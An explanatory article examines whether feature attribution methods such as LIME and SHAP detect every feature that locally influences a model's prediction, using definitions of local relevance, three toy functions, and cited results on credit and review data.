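# Do feature attribution methods find every feature that locally influences a model's prediction?

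## What does it mean for a feature to influence a prediction locally?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each feature influenced it. Features are the values the model takes as input, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, and the output is a number or a label. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents a framework that covers 26 explanation methods. It distinguishes local interpretability, which concerns a single prediction such as one patient's diagnosis, from global interpretability, which concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

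A feature can be important to a model globally but have no influence on a particular prediction. For example, a bank's model might rely heavily on income for most customers but reject one man solely because of a missed payment, so that no change in his income would have helped him.

The model is a function f of features x1, x2 and so on, and the target point is the input whose prediction needs explaining. Many attribution methods need only query access, which means they can get the model's output for any input but have no access to its internals. Two of the best known are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around the target point, and SHAP, which averages what a feature adds to the output over many combinations of the other features. There are fewer options without query access. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates importance from only a table of data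 and predictions, so it can reflect patterns in the data but cannot check its scores against the model's behaviour on new inputs.

### The model and the world

*RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) introduces its attribution method with the example of a person whose loan application a bank has refused. The applicant asks whether there is some critical detail to change. The answer depends on the bank's model, which can be wrong about whether income predicts default among borrowers and still refuse the loan. Lemhadri and colleagues call influence on the model's output "prediction importance", to distinguish it from measures that also depend on how the data came about.

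The distinction matters in practice because a feature can be associated with the outcome without the model using it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and body mass index was deliberately left out. They then scored all five features with two variants of SHAP. The variant that fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones gave body mass index a score of zero. The other variant fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, and it gave body mass index a nonzero score because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

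A model can also depend on a feature that is statistically redundant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a model that outputs the average of two features that are always equal in the data. Once you know one feature, the other adds no information about the outcome, but the model depends on both. Changing the first from 0 to 2 while the second stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, even though no such input occurs in the data.

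Which kind of relevance matters depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues tried both variants on loan data, setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values and measuring the change in the model's predicted risk of default. The ranking that reflected the model lowered the predicted risk much further. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that reflected the data recovered more of those 40. A biologist uses the model only to find the genes and cares little about which model it is. But an applicant who is refused a loan has to deal with the model that scored them, so they need to know which features are relevant to that model. Whether a method misses an influential feature is also a question about relevance to the model.

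### Sparsity and detection power

Lemhadri and colleagues set two requirements for a local attribution method. Sparsity requires that a feature not involved in the model receive no importance, and detection power requires that every locally relevant feature receive some. They loosely compare these requirements to avoiding the two kinds of error in a statistical test. A test can report an effect that doesn't exist (a false alarm, or type I error) or miss one that does, and statisticians call its ability to avoid misses its power. In attribution, sparsity rules out one sort of false alarm, while detection power rules out misses.

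The comparison with a statistical test is useful but limited. In a test, the same hypothesis is either true or false, so false alarms and misses cover every case. Sparsity and detection power do not, because sparsity only rules out crediting features that the model never uses anywhere, while detection power concerns features that matter near the target point. A feature that the model uses for other people but not for this applicant falls under neither requirement. A method could therefore satisfy both properties perfectly by giving every feature the model uses anywhere the same nonzero score at every target point, which would tell the applicant nothing about their own case. The two properties are thus a minimum, and judging a local method also requires considering the features it credits needlessly.

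Detection power has no exact meaning until we define "locally relevant". Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which they attribute to the term's subjectivity. They offer one sufficient condition for relevance, a nonzero gradient (explained below), and leave a formal definition to future work. At least four definitions are available, and they lead to different answers.

### Four definitions of local relevance

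The simplest definition uses the gradient, the list of slopes of f at the target point, one for each feature. A feature is relevant if its slope is not zero, so that a tiny change to it changes the output. For a model that adds up weighted features, the relevant features are, as expected, the ones with nonzero weights.

Under a single-change test, which allows larger changes, a feature influences the prediction if replacing its value with some other permitted value, while every other feature stays fixed, changes the output. People ordinarily reason about causes in much the same way, as when they ask whether a bank would have refused them if they had earned more. Covert and colleagues trace the practice of explaining by removing things to the same kind of counterfactual reasoning, and to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for the factor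 of interest.

Neighbourhood dependence allows the other features to vary too. A feature is relevant if two inputs near the target point differ only in that feature and get different outputs. This definition depends on what counts as "near". Raskutti and colleagues count a feature as locally irrelevant if there is some neighbourhood of the point, however small, in which the output does not depend on it. A relevant feature must therefore affect the output in every neighbourhood of the point. The alternative is to fix a radius r in advance and consider every input within that distance, as *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) does in its definition of a local explanation. A fixed radius can include features that Raskutti and colleagues' definition leaves out, but the radius has to be chosen.

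The last definition comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Without the minimality condition, every feature would count as relevant, because the full set of features is always sufficient. For models that output numbers, the definition also needs a tolerance. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) treats two outputs as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

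A known duality connects sufficient sets to the other definitions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) explain in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal group of features whose joint change can alter the prediction. The definition therefore extends the single-change test to groups. When a group contains only one feature, that feature must be in every sufficient set, so the single-change test identifies exactly the necessary features.

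### Three small functions

Three functions are enough to set the definitions against each other.

Function (a) is the product x1·x2 at the target point (0, 0), a toy example from Lemhadri and colleagues. The output there is 0.

Function (b) outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is positive and 0 otherwise, and the target point is (1, 1). For example, an output of 1 could mean that a bank refuses an applicant, where x1 is positive if their debts are too high and x2 is positive if their credit history is too short. The applicant at (1, 1) has both problems, and either one alone would be enough for a refusal.

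Function (c) comes from *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026). It has six features, each between −1 and 1. The output is x1 + x2 when x6 is negative or zero, and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive. The model never uses x5. A bank that scored new customers with one formula and existing customers with another would have a model like this. The target point is x1 = x2 = 0.5, x3 = x4 = −0.5, x5 = 0 and x6 = −0.5, where the output is 1.

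With a tolerance of 0.5 for sufficient sets, the relevant features are as follows.

| Definition | (a) x1·x2 at (0, 0) | (b) x1 or x2 positive, at (1, 1) | (c) two regimes, x6 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero gradient | none | none | x1, x2 |
| Output changes when the feature alone changes | none | none | x1, x2, x6 |
| Dependence within distance r | x1, x2 for any r | none if r is below 1.41; otherwise x1, x2 | x1, x2 if r is at most 0.5; otherwise x1, x2, x3, x4, x6 |
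| Member of a minimal sufficient set | x1, x2 | x1, x2 | x1, x2, x6 |

In (a), the slope for x1 is x2 and the slope for x2 is x1, so both slopes are zero at the target. Changing one feature alone also leaves the output at 0, because the other feature is still 0. But the output is 0.01 at (0.1, 0.1) and −0.01 at (−0.1, 0.1), and smaller steps of the same kind also change it, so the output depends on both features arbitrarily close to the target. Holding either feature at 0 keeps the output at 0, so {x1} and {x2} are each a minimal sufficient set.

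The point (0, 0) is admittedly unusual. At (0.1, 0.1), both slopes are 0.1 and the gradient test finds both features. But changing one feature at a time can still miss them if the user cares only about output changes of at least a certain size, such as 0.5. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), x1 alone would have to rise to 5.1 to change the output that much, which may be far outside any realistic range, whereas raising both features to about 0.71 is enough.

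A natural fix is to vary x1 at many typical values of x2, instead of only at the present one, and average the results. Statisticians call this average partial dependence. Raskutti and colleagues use the same product of x1 and x2 to show how partial dependence can fail. If the features are independent and x2 averages zero, the average output is zero for every value of x1, because the positive and negative effects cancel. RbX, which searches in many directions around the target point, gives both features a nonzero score.

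Function (b) is a more serious problem for the gradient and single-change tests because they fail across a whole region. Wherever x1 and x2 are both positive, the function is flat and no single change alters the output. This region contains a quarter of all inputs if the features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Real networks go flat in a similar way when their confidence is very high. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradient maps for ten images of a handwritten zero, five that the network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. The maps for the high-confidence images were nearly blank, although the network was obviously using the pixels.

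Changing one feature at a time can also fail to change a prediction on real credit data. Lemhadri and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to the records of 2,502 credit applicants and picked one person at random, whom the tree rated a bad risk. No change to a single feature would have turned the rating to good, but changing two together would have. One applicant doesn't show how common such cases are, but Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) counted them in a larger dataset of the same kind in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. Their logistic regression model refused 56.1% of 5,842 people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% only by changing two or more at once, and 22.2% not at all.

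These percentages are based only on changes that a person could in principle make, so age, for example, is held fixed. This restriction also helps explain why joint changes can be necessary even in a model as simple as logistic regression. The model adds up weighted features, and every feature with a nonzero weight moves the predicted probability a little. But the applicant receives a yes or a no, and often no single permitted change is big enough to move the total past the threshold. The same feature can therefore pass the gradient test on the model's score and fail the single-change test on its decision, so an explanation has to specify whether it is about the score or the decision.

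### Does the switch count?

Gradients seem to work well on function (c), because they pick out only x1 and x2, the two features in the active formula. Amoukou and Brunel call these features "truly local active". By that standard SHAP does worse, since it can also give credit to x3 and x4.

Whether x6 influences the prediction locally is harder to decide. Its slope is zero because a small nudge leaves the target in the same regime. However, raising x6 above zero drops the output from 1 to −1, which is as large a change as any single feature can cause here by switching to the other formula. Every minimal sufficient set must also contain x6, because fixing the other features can't keep the output near 1 if x6 is free to change sign. Amoukou and Brunel leave the question open. They exclude x6 when they score attribution methods on this function, because it could also be considered a globally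 important feature and including it might bias the comparison.

That is a reasonable way to run a benchmark, but it doesn't fully show whether a method finds every influential feature. Which features count as influential seems to depend on the question. If an applicant wants to know how the score would respond to small improvements, only x1 and x2 matter. If the question is why the score is 1 rather than something quite different, an answer that omits x6 leaves out the reason the bank used this formula. And if x6 encoded a protected characteristic such as sex, few people would accept that it had no influence just because its slope was zero.

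Even the relevance of x3 and x4 can depend on the target. If the target moves so that both equal 0.5, the two formulas both output 1. Flipping x6 alone then leaves the output unchanged, so the single-change test misses x6. The set {x1, x2, x6} is still sufficient, but so is {x1, x2, x3, x4}, because fixing both sums at 1 gives the same output in either regime. Under the sufficient-set definition, x3 and x4 are now relevant, although the active formula does not use them. Huang and Marques-Silva find the same pattern in a three-feature logical switch, where the feature in the inactive branch is relevant when the two branches agree and irrelevant at a point where they do not.

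### Few features or all of them

Some explanations should leave out features that are influential under these definitions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and Cheon and colleagues report that the consumer finance regulator recommends giving up to four. Some researchers make brevity part of the definition of an explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* requires low complexity as well as low error, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses Occam's razor to justify leaving out features that are not in any minimal sufficient set.

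A short explanation can be correct and still miss a relevant feature. In (b), "your debts are too high" fully explains the bank's refusal, since high debts alone guaranteed it. But it is a poor guide to action, because an applicant who pays off the debts and reapplies will be refused again, this time for the short credit history.

An auditor has even less use for a single sufficient reason. Huang, Cooper and colleagues ask the question an auditor needs answered, which is whether a sensitive feature can occur in at least one explanation of a decision. One explanation without the feature doesn't settle this, because another equally valid explanation might contain it. For this purpose, missing a feature does more harm than listing a few extra ones, since someone can check the extras.

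For recourse, meaning the ability to get a better decision, an applicant needs a slightly different set of features, namely those that they can change and that would help, including any that help only in combination. Cheon and colleagues built four-feature explanations for their logistic regression model and found that 92.7% of those from LIME and 77.3% of those from SHAP contained no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself. No such feature existed for 59.0% of the refused applicants, so even a perfect method would have failed them on this measure. The remaining 33.7 percentage points for LIME and 18.3 for SHAP are cases in which such a feature existed but the explanation omitted it.

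## How does LIME choose features, and when does it overlook one?

LIME can omit an influential feature for several reasons, which arise at different steps of the method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, whose name is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has five steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the target point. For a product review, this means deleting random words.
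2. Query the model for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the target.
4. Fit a linear model, the surrogate, to the weighted outputs, using at most K features.
5. Report those features and their coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies z. The surrogate works on z′, a simplified version of each copy, which for text is a list of 1s and 0s recording which words remain. The weight π(z), known as the kernel, is

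π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the target x, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses K features or fewer and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K by least squares.

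The simplest reason LIME misses features is that it limits each explanation to K of them. If twelve features influence a prediction and K is 10, the explanation will omit at least two, however well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues impose this limit because people can't make sense of hundreds of weights at once. A user can raise K to include more features, but LIME can still miss some for other reasons, even when K equals the total number of features.

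### What "near" means in a table of data

LIME's public software also handles tables of numbers, and its default procedure for them changes what "local" means. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the software divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training records. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. The surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the target and a 0 for each feature that did not. The coefficient for income therefore estimates the effect of having an income in the applicant's own quartile rather than in any other.

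This version measures distance by counting the features that fall in a different bin from the target's. If that count is m and there are d features, the default weight is exp(−m/(1.5d)). A sample that differs from the target in every feature has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches it in every feature. Each feature has a three-in-four chance of landing in a different bin, so most samples differ from the target in most features. The default surrogate is therefore fitted to nearly the whole range of the data, with slightly more weight on samples near the target.

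Garreau and von Luxburg show that with a wide kernel and four bins, a feature's coefficient approaches 4/3 times the difference between the model's average output when the feature is in the target's bin and its average output overall. This is close to partial dependence, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the same way.

Binning also means that two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them quite differently. Users can turn binning off. Lemhadri and colleagues did so in their credit-scoring example and report that LIME performed much better.

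### LIME on the three small functions

Without binning, the surrogate uses the feature values themselves, and we can calculate what LIME would report for functions (a), (b) and (c). Suppose the sampling and weighting together amount to drawing each feature independently from a bell curve centred on the target, with standard deviation s. With enough samples, each coefficient is then the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the feature's variance. In the table, the narrow kernel has s = 0.1 and the medium one has s = 0.5, ignoring any limits on the features' range. The very wide kernel gives equal weight to all inputs whose features lie between −1 and 1.

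| Function and target | Features | Narrow | Medium | Very wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) x1·x2 at (0, 0) | x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) x1 or x2 positive, at (1, 1) | x1, x2 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.375 |
| (c) two regimes, x6 = −0.5 | x1, x2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| | x3, x4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| | x5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | x6 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 |

In (a), every sample (u, v) has an equally likely counterpart (u, −v) with the opposite output, so the effects cancel as they do in partial dependence, and the best-fitting plane is flat. Changing the kernel width or drawing more samples would not help. At (0.1, 0.1), any symmetric kernel centred there gives two coefficients of 0.1, which match the gradient. For this function, LIME therefore detects no more than the gradient does, even though it covers a wider area.

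A wider kernel does help in (b), where the gradient is zero. The output changes only if both features drop to zero or below, and with the medium kernel this happens in about one sample in 1,900. A run of 5,000 samples, the software's default, would contain two or three such samples on average, and about one run in thirteen would contain none. In those runs the output never varies, so the samples provide no evidence that either feature matters.

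On function (c), LIME overlooks x6 when the kernel is either narrow or very wide. The narrow kernel covers only inputs where one formula applies, so LIME recovers the gradient and gives x6 a coefficient of zero. With the very wide kernel, half of the samples use x1 + x2 and half use x3 + x4. The coefficients for x1 and x3 are each half of what they would be if their own formula always applied, so active and inactive features look alike. The switch x6 again gets a coefficient of zero, because both formulas average zero over all inputs. LIME finds x6 only with the medium kernel, because the two formulas give very different outputs near this target. But if K were 2, LIME would report x6 and only one of x1 and x2, which matter equally.

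Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on a version of this function with unequal weights and also found nonzero scores for a feature that the active formula does not use.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the target. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the user the result. This would expose the failure in (a), where the surrogate explains none of the variation in the output, but not the missing switch in (c), because the fit is perfect with the narrow kernel.

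### Choosing the kernel width

The same trade-off appears with trained models. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, each with its own linear rule based on three features. They trained a random forest on the data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the top three features each time. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features the tree split on and missed those in the region's own rule. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times closer to one of these points, LIME recovered the three features in that region's rule.

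The features that separate the regions have the same role as x6, so they shouldn't all be counted as false alarms. They still did harm by taking up limited places in the explanation. The forest also may not have learned exactly the rules that generated the data, which makes the test less clean than one on a known function.

There is no known rule for choosing the right width on real data. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a random forest to the records of 1,000 German credit applicants and computed LIME coefficients at two widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths, so at least some features would have switched between counting for an applicant and counting against them.

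Narrowing the kernel also has drawbacks. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number needed rises steeply when the kernel is narrow and there are many features. Under the default binning, an extremely narrow kernel drives every coefficient to zero, because only samples that share the target's bin for every feature carry meaningful weight, and the surrogate receives the same input for all of them.

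### How a linear model can lose a feature

The failures so far involve functions that no straight line fits. A linear model ought to be easy, since the surrogate has the same form. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed this case in a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME. They kept the bins but weighted samples by their ordinary distance from the target, assumed normally distributed data and set no limit K. For a model f(x) = a1x1 + a2x2 + … + b, they proved that with many samples the coefficient of feature j approaches

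βj = −aj · θj / (αj(1 − αj))

Here aj is the model's own weight on the feature, which is also its slope. A feature with no weight gets a coefficient of zero, and the others get coefficients proportional to their slopes. The factor of proportionality differs between features, however. It depends on αj, the share of the weighted samples that fall in the target's bin, and on

θj = (s/√(2π)) · [exp(−(q₊ − m)²/(2s²)) − exp(−(q₋ − m)²/(2s²))]

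where q₋ and q₊ are the edges of the bin, and m and s are the centre and spread of the weighted samples along that feature. The two exponentials are equal, and θj vanishes, when both edges are equally far from m. In other words, LIME loses the feature when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the target's bin. The feature's average value is then the same inside the bin as outside it, so being in the bin makes no difference to a linear model's average output.

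This can happen because m depends on the kernel width. It lies between the target's value and the average of the data. A narrow kernel puts m close to the target's value, and widening the kernel moves it towards the average. If the middle of the bin lies between those two values, one width puts m exactly at the middle.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate the effect with the model 10x1 − 10x2, in which both features matter equally. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, so the second feature looks much less important. At a width of 0.53, its coefficient drops to zero while the first feature's does not, and the user sees no sign in the explanation that a feature is missing.

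Their later analysis covers the software's default weights, which are based on counting bins instead of measuring distance. For linear models, the kernel width then has no effect on the coefficient, which equals the model's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's mean in the target's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. The coefficient can still be zero if the bins happen to make those two values equal. In one experiment with evenly spread data and a linear model of ten features, changing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

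Skewed data can produce the same result with the default four bins. If the mean incomes in the four quartiles are 10, 20, 30 and 60 thousand dollars, the average of the first, second and fourth is 30 thousand, the same as the mean of the third. An applicant in the third quartile would therefore get a coefficient of zero for income, no matter how heavily the model relied on it. That coefficient is defensible as a measure of whether the applicant's income is unusual, but it is a poor measure of whether changing that income would affect the prediction.

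### Unused features and sampling noise

LIME does better at ignoring features that the model never uses. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model, the default tabular version gives such features a coefficient of zero, up to noise from the random sampling. Lemhadri and colleagues state that LIME does not satisfy sparsity, which requires a coefficient of exactly zero in every run. The two claims are compatible because the theorem describes the value that the coefficient approaches as the number of samples grows. In 46 of 1,000 runs on Lemhadri and colleagues' credit-scoring tree, the noise was large enough that a feature absent from the tree outscored one that the tree uses.

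Noise also makes a nonzero score weak evidence that LIME has detected a feature. On function (a) with s = 1 and 5,000 samples, the coefficients of x1 and x2 would typically differ from zero by about 0.024, and the coefficient of an unused third feature by about 0.014. Unless K limits the number of features, all three almost always get a nonzero score, so the unused feature would technically count as detected along with x1 and x2. The scores have random signs, and a single run couldn't reliably distinguish x1 and x2 from the unused feature. Averaged over many runs, all three scores would approach zero.

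The theorem on unused features depends on LIME drawing each feature independently, which often produces unrealistic combinations of values. Sampling from real records would avoid those combinations, but it can make LIME credit a feature the model never uses and miss one it does use. Suppose a model outputs x1² and never uses x2, but x2 equals x1² in every record. A linear surrogate fitted to real records would match the model perfectly by giving x2 a coefficient of 1 and x1 a coefficient of 0.

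Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME can also credit a feature at a point where the model is flat, even though the model uses that feature only elsewhere. They trained a decision tree on a function with a single bump and explained its predictions at points far from the bump. A decision tree's output is constant within each of a set of rectangular regions, so the model was flat at these points. If a point shared a bin with the bump along one feature, that feature still received a high coefficient, because LIME's default distance measure treats a point at the far end of the other feature's range as only one bin away. They expect such artifacts to be less visible when there are many features, because points then line up less often.

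### LIME's own recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews as positive or negative, and limited both to at most ten words per review. These models are simple enough to read, so the researchers knew which words mattered for each prediction. LIME drew 15,000 samples per review and reported up to ten words. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

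One of the comparison methods greedily removed words one at a time until the prediction changed. It did much worse on the trees because removing a single word often had no effect. LIME avoids this problem by deleting many words at once.

The result is evidence that LIME can detect relevant features, but the test conditions were favourable. K was set to 10 and there were at most ten relevant words, so the limit on the length of the explanation could not cause a miss. Ribeiro and colleagues also reported only recall in this test, not precision, which is the share of reported features that are relevant. If the model used four words of a review, LIME could list those four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

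The models also suited LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, later proved that the text version gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. For a linear model, a word's LIME coefficient is roughly the model's weight on the word multiplied by a measure of its prominence in the document. The text version doesn't use bins, so it avoids the cancellation that affects tabular data. For other models, its explanations are still sensitive to kernel width. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25.

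Lemhadri and colleagues point out that 90% is less impressive than it sounds for a sparse additive model, because the gradient alone would find all the relevant features and no others. On this view, LIME's advantage must come from models where slopes are uninformative, and the logistic regression half of the test includes no such models.

### Attempts to improve the sampling

Much of the later work changes how LIME samples or what kind of model it fits. *ABLE* (2025) lists several variants with better sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME, and proposes building the local model from pairs of adversarial points. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples from a ball around the target and replaces the linear surrogate with a flexible curve-fitting method. Its surrogate had significantly lower error than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, and its results varied less. *Enhancing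 LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree.

These papers judge explanations mainly by fidelity (how closely the surrogate matches the model near the target) and stability (how little the explanation changes between runs or under small changes to the input). Both are useful, but neither measures recall, the share of locally influential features that the explanation finds. With enough samples, standard LIME is perfectly stable on (a) but misses both features, because it gives them zero weight every time. A surrogate that can represent interactions could in principle find them.

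Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that fidelity depends on where it is measured. He fitted logistic surrogates to a small neural network around 50 target points near its decision boundary. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the targets, where only 4.3% of the samples fell. A surrogate can therefore score well overall but fit poorly near the point being explained.

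In a second experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions made by random forests trained on US census records, with binning turned off. He compared LIME's own sampling with a version that resampled real records similar to the target. The two versions ranked different features first in 90.0% of cases, whereas redrawing the real records changed the top feature in 8.0%, so most of the disagreement was not random noise. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of held-out real records. LIME's surrogates also fitted nearby real records less well, with an average squared error of 0.017 compared with 0.006.

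This doesn't prove that LIME's top feature was wrong, because the forests' relevant features are unknown and the two sampling methods differed in several ways. A better fit wouldn't show which top feature was right either. When Burger shuffled each feature separately among the resampled records, breaking the links between features, the surrogates' error on real records barely changed, but the top-ranked feature changed in 20.4% of cases.

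## How does SHAP score features, and can one that matters get zero?

SHAP can give an influential feature a score of zero even when the score is computed exactly. The score is an average of several changes in the model's output, and those changes can cancel. SHAP can also give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect at the target point, because the average includes the model's outputs at inputs far from that point.

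### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value that bears his name in the 1950s for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns a payoff and has to divide it. Each player receives the average amount by which the payoff changes when they join, over all the orders in which the players could arrive. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

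φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value function v(S) is what the model is taken to output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula for the first is

φ1 = ½ · [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ · [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

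The first bracket is the effect of adding x1 when nothing else is known, and the second is its effect once x2 is known.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP is the only attribution method that satisfies four properties: efficiency, symmetry, uninformativeness and additivity. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the target and v(∅), the output with no features known. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that make equal contributions, and additivity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Uninformativeness, also called the dummy axiom, gives zero to a feature that never changes v. None of the four properties requires a feature that does change v to get a nonzero score, so they do not include detection power.

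Computing the scores exactly requires the value of v for each of the 2^d sets of features, which is over a billion sets for 30 features. The software therefore usually estimates the scores. KernelSHAP, its best-known general method, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to their values, much as LIME does. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the estimates with exact Shapley values for a class of classifiers that allows fast exact computation, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The rest of this section concerns exact values, so estimation error does not cause the failures it describes.

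### Three value functions

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so v has to supply values for the unknown features. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(xS, b). The unknown features take their values from one reference input b, such as an average customer.
- **Marginal average:** v(S) = E[f(xS, X)]. The unknown features take their values from a randomly chosen background record, whatever the known features are, and v averages the outputs over many such records.
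- **Conditional average:** v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. The average covers only inputs that share the target's values on the known features.

Here xS stands for the target's values on the features in S. KernelSHAP uses the marginal average, and Covert and colleagues list the original SHAP under both kinds of average. If the features are independent, the two averages are the same.

With a baseline or a marginal average, a feature i that the model never uses always scores zero, so both methods satisfy sparsity. Replacing a stand-in value of that feature with its actual value cannot change any output, so v(S ∪ {i}) equals v(S) for every S.

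The conditional average does not. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two features follow a joint bell curve with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Take a target with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.25. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. If only x2 is known, the expected value of x1 is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so v({2}) = 1. Once x1 is known, the output is 0.5 whether or not x2 is known too. The scores are

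φ1 = ½ · (0.5 − 0) + ½ · (0.5 − 1) = 0

φ2 = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5

SHAP gives all the credit to the unused feature and zero to the only feature the model uses. The target isn't especially unusual, since its x2 is about 1.4 standard deviations from the value expected given x1.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional average, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability. It also avoids the unrealistic inputs that the marginal average creates by mixing one person's values with another's. But its scores describe the data as well as the model, as the earlier body mass index example showed. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call its use controversial because unrelated features get nonzero scores.

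With a single baseline, a feature scores zero if the baseline and the target have the same value for it, because switching between them changes nothing. This happens however much the model relies on the feature. For example, if an applicant with an average income is compared with an average customer, income scores zero. More generally, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs at the inputs used to represent the sets of features. With one baseline, those inputs combine target and baseline values, and the scores don't reflect what the model does on any other input.

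### SHAP on the three small functions

The table below gives exact scores for functions (a), (b) and (c). For the marginal average, every feature is independent and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The single baseline is (1, 1) for (a) and (−1, −1) for (b). For (c), it is a point where x6 is 0.5 and every other feature is 0.

| Function and target | Features | Marginal average | Single baseline |
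|---|---|---|---|
| (a) x1·x2 at (0, 0) | x1, x2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (b) x1 or x2 positive, at (1, 1) | x1, x2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| (c) two regimes, x6 = −0.5 | x1, x2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| | x3, x4 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| | x5 | 0 | 0 |
| | x6 | 0.5 | 1 |

In (a), the marginal average misses both features. The average of x1·x2 over the background is 0, and fixing either feature at 0 also gives 0, so v is 0 for every set and both features score 0. With the baseline (1, 1), the output starts at 1. Whichever feature is set to 0 first lowers it to 0, and the second changes nothing, so each gets −½. But a baseline of (1, 0) would again give both features zero.

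SHAP with the marginal average can miss a feature even when both the gradient and the single-change test find it. In (a), the gradient is also zero, but at (1, 0) the slope for x2 is 1, and raising x2 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. SHAP still gives x2 a score of zero, because v is 0 for every set at this target as well.

A feature that influences the prediction can also score zero in a linear model. If the features are independent, the marginal average gives feature i a score of ai(xi − E[Xi]), which is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature at its average value therefore scores zero, whatever its weight. As with tabular LIME, the score depends on how unusual the value is, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing that value.

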